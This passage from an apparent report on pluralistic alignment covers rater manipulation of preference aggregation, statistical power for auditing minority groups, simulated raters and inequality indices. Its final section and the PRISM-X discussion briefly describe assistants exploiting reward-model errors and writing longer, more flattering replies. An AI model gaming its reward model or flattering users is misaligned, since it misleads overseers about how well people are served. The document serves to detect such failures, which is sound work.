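This mechanism deters a lone liar but not necessarily a group. If seven minority users collude under the mean rule, B beats A by 16 points. Removing any one of them wouldn't change the result, so none of them has to pay. Charges also make influence depend partly on what people can afford.

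**Population-proportional alignment.** Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each reply about as often as people rank it first. Pooled comparisons do not reveal those shares, but they do set upper limits. If a reply loses to some rival in 80% of comparisons, at most 20% of people can rank it first. For each reply $i$, the method finds the lowest win rate $u_i$ against any rival and sets

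$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

It uses no group labels, so raters gain nothing by claiming false membership, although extra accounts would still help them.

Suppose a fraction $w$ of raters share a favourite whose lowest win rate is $u$. By misreporting, they can raise its probability to at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{1+w}{2}$$

For a bloc of 1%, the simpler limit on the right is 50.5%, but the bloc can come close to it only if its favourite reply already beats every rival in nearly all comparisons. If nobody outside the bloc likes that reply, $u$ equals $w$ and the limit is 1%. Kim and colleagues stress that this limits a group's influence without removing every incentive to lie, so it is not strategyproofness in the usual sense.

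In the example with 100 users, the method gives A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. If the minority falsely ranks B last, C's probability rises to its limit of 20%, but the method no longer gives B, and the minority's average satisfaction falls from 2.8 to 2.6. Even when everyone reports honestly, always giving B would do better, raising the minority's average to 4 and the overall mean from 7.1 to 7.2.

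Kim and colleagues simulated manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite film being chosen by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under a version of their method that leans slightly toward majority favourites, the gain was less than 0.1 points. The films chosen by the fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF.

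### Whether real raters misreport

There is little evidence that raters lie to steer an assistant. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that raters can benefit from lying, and two other groups, Kim and colleagues and Ni and Lai, simulated raters who lie. Park and colleagues suggest that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to gain influence, but they give this as an illustration, without data.

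Paid raters probably have little motive to lie, since they may not know which rule the developer uses and may never use the assistant. Public feedback buttons and open consultations are easier to manipulate, because organizers can recruit supporters or create extra accounts.

Inconsistent answers are much better documented. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that, in two datasets used for RLHF, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A lying bloc of 1% of raters could move a mean on that scale by at most 1 point. A developer's decision about whose answers to discard may therefore affect the result far more than a small group of liars could.

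## Checking that the worst served are better served

A claim that a new assistant serves minorities better than the old one is hard to check, because there is usually less data about minorities than about anyone else. With small samples, the worst-served group tends to look worse off than it is, and noise can hide a real improvement.

### Planning the test before training

The developer should choose the groups, the rating scale and the smallest improvement that would matter before training starts. Otherwise, it could easily find a grouping afterwards that makes the results look good. If the developer tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even when nothing has changed.

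The test needs new raters as well as new prompts. A reward model can learn the individual habits of the few people who represented a small group, and testing on the same people would not reveal this. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can succeed for each age group and each gender separately but still fail for particular combinations of the two.

People should judge the replies, because training has already pushed the assistant toward whatever the reward model overrates. But a reply's length can sway people. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people who had rated replies two years earlier returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The models trained on raters' preferences wrote longer and more flattering replies than the original model, so part of their success came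 from length. An auditor can limit this effect by comparing replies of similar length.

The results should include each group's average, with its 95% interval and number of raters, along with the overall mean, the minimum and an inequality index such as Atkinson's. In the example with 100 users, a developer who reported only the minimum and the index could present reply C as the best of the three and hide its much lower mean.

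### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose raters compare each model's replies with the same set of benchmark replies, and the auditor wants to know whether one group's win rate has changed by $d$. The number of judgments needed from that group for each model is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the win rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a 5-point change from a win rate near 50%, $n$ is about 1,570. A 10-point change needs about 390. With 50 judgments per model, the number of prompts in the MaxMin-RLHF tests, an auditor could reliably detect only a change of about 28 points.

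All 1,570 judgments must come from the group in question. If the group makes up 20% of a representative sample, the auditor needs 7,850 judgments per model, so recruiting extra members of the group is cheaper.

An auditor also learns less from several judgments by one person than from the same number by different people. If each person gives $m$ judgments and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the auditor needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgments. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the total rises from 1,570 to about 2,980.

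Raters can instead compare the two models' replies directly. About 785 judgments in total are then enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. But a direct comparison shows only which model the group prefers, and the group may dislike both.

### Why the lowest result misleads

Suppose an assistant has a true win rate of 60% in each of 20 groups, and each group supplies 100 judgments. Each group's estimated win rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 51% and the highest about 69%, an 18-point gap between groups that don't actually differ. Even with 400 judgments per group, the lowest estimate would average 55%, and with 1,600 it would average 58%. Chance also determines which group comes last, so a repeat of the test has only a 1 in 20 chance of identifying the same "worst group".

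The same effect can hide a real improvement. Suppose the old assistant had a true win rate of 65% in 19 groups and 50% in the other, and the new one has 60% in all 20. The worst-served group has gained 10 points. But with 100 judgments per group, the lowest observed win rate averages about 50% for the old assistant and 51% for the new one.

**Testing a named group.** The simplest remedy is to name the group of concern in advance, perhaps because earlier data showed that the old assistant served it badly. About 385 judgments per model would then detect the 10-point gain with 80% power. Testing all 20 groups requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of judgments needed to detect a 5-point change from 1,570 per group to nearly 3,000.

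If nobody knows which group is worst served, the auditor can split the sample, using half the raters to find the group with the lowest win rate and the other half to estimate that group's win rate. If all 20 groups have a true win rate of 60%, the estimate from the second half averages 60%. However, the auditor may pick the wrong group from the first half, so the result can make the worst-served group look better off than it is.

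**Shrinkage.** The auditor can also pull each group's estimate toward the overall mean, and pull harder when the estimate is noisy:

$$\tilde p_g = \bar p + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}\,(\hat p_g - \bar p)$$

Here $\hat p_g$ is the group's observed win rate, $s_g$ is its standard error, $\bar p$ is the overall mean, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true win rates. If $\tau$ is 5 points and the mean is 60%, an observed win rate of 45% becomes 52% if it comes from 100 judgments and 57% if it comes from 25. The adjustment reduces the average error across groups, but a small group whose true win rate is 45% will look close to average, so the auditor should publish the raw figures as well.

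### What existing data can and cannot show

A few public datasets record who gave each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains many people's safety ratings of the same conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

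| Dataset | Raters | Countries | Judgments | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 | 68,371 ratings | English only; mostly White, Western and educated; raters wrote their own prompts |
| DICES-990 | 173 | US and India | 60 to 70 per conversation | Safety only |
| DICES-350 | 123, of whom 104 remained after quality checks | US | Each rater judged all 350 conversations | Safety only |
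| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | Five countries; only 2,582 prompts have ten or more raters |

The PRISM paper uses its data to show how an average can mislead. It simulates panels of 100 Americans who choose a model for everyone. All-White panels seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but they left non-White people worse off.

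Because PRISM's raters mostly judged replies to different prompts, a gap between two groups' ratings may reflect differences in what they asked about. Community Alignment has more raters judging replies to the same prompts, but ten raters on a prompt would include only two members of a 20% minority on average. An auditor would have to combine many prompts to draw any conclusion about that group.

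A dataset can also miss a group's wishes because none of the replies on offer meets them. A grieving user may want a reply that draws on faith, but if every candidate is secular, the user's choice won't show that preference. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English replies of 21 models matched the values of only 41% of respondents. When the researchers asked one model for four replies with diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. An auditor could use such replies as benchmarks.

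Two large datasets from 2026 do not measure how well an assistant served people. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons, but the respondents never saw the replies being compared. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of story games, which show what the players found engaging.

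These datasets can be used to test whether a reward model predicts each group's choices. They contain no judgments of a newly trained assistant's replies, so evaluating those replies requires new judgments.

### Can simulated raters stand in for minorities?

New judgments are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to simulate the raters. In the PRISM-X experiment, GPT-4o simulated each returning participant, using that person's demographics and written values. Its estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated almost perfectly with people's, but it was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. It identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32% of the time after holding its own conversations instead. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a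 favourite 69% of the time. A simulation can therefore predict average popularity well and still be a poor guide to who is badly served.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of 971 people. Without demographic instructions, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. Telling the instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater made them match Black raters less well, especially on offensiveness, where the models seem to have exaggerated how much groups differ from the average. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

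A statistical test of whether a model can replace human raters may not catch this. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of several human ratings of each item with a model's and checks that agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. In the paper's main experiments, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. But suppose raters always split 80 to 20 along group lines. Two random raters agree 68% of the time, while a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. Replacing a rater with the model would raise agreement, so the model would pass even though it never gives the minority's answer. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test within each group when the aim is to represent groups.

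Simulated raters are more useful for deciding which real raters to pay. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes spending a limited budget for human ratings on the groups where the model makes the largest errors. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) warns that models may misjudge marginalized or rare groups and recommends regular human audits. The final evidence for a claim about a minority should come from members of that minority.

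### Measuring inequality in a live product

An assistant may serve people differently once they use it every day. There is a precedent for checking this at LinkedIn, where Saint-Jacques and colleagues calculated the Atkinson index of measures such as visits per user in thousands of product experiments. In each experiment, some users got a new feature and others did not, so a difference between the two groups' indices shows the feature's effect on inequality. They also derived a standard error for the index to separate real effects from chance. If a feature raises the index by 0.01, someone who accepts the chosen $\varepsilon$ would give up about 1% of all visits rather than release it.

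Every month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects and met the people who ran them. Many of the effects were unintended. One change promoted a feature without reducing average use of the rest of the site, but it made engagement more unequal. LinkedIn eventually cancelled the change. Improvements to speed and reliability often helped the least active users most. The index can detect such effects without group labels, but the team then had to work out who had gained or lost.

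An experiment on only some users can show inequality falling when it is rising across all users. Suppose three equal-sized groups visit 1, 5 and 10 times a week, and a feature offered only to the second and third groups raises the second group's visits to 8. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the index falls from 0.057 to 0.006 among the users in the experiment but rises from 0.309 to 0.320 across everyone. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on the whole site. The index rises here even though no group visits less, so it should be reported alongside each group's own result.

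For an assistant, visits would be a poor measure of satisfaction, since people may return because it flatters them or because it needs several attempts to answer. A developer could instead apply the same method to ratings from a random sample of users and ask them follow-up questions about whether the advice helped.

### Signs of failure

**The worst-off group's score rises only on the reward model.** Suppose the minority's predicted satisfaction climbs from 2 to 5 during training, but new minority raters still give the replies a 2. The assistant has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. APPA's tests could not have revealed this, because the same model predicted the groups' answers for both training and testing. The developer should have raters from that group compare the new replies, then refit the reward model on those comparisons before training further.

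**All groups fall together.** If the majority's satisfaction drops from 9 to 2 and the minority's from 2 to 1.5, both groups are worse off, but the gap shrinks from 7 points to half a point and the Atkinson index falls from 0.30 to 0.01. A developer who reports only gaps or indices could present this as progress.

**The gain disappears under another grouping.** Suppose the average satisfaction of the 20 minority users rises from 2 to 4. The 15 users under 60 went from 2 to 5, but the five older users fell from 2 to 1, so the worst-served people are worse off than before. Wu and Bodhwani suggest repeating the analysis under other plausible groupings. The developer should choose a few of these in advance, because a search through enough groupings will always find one that appears to be worse off.
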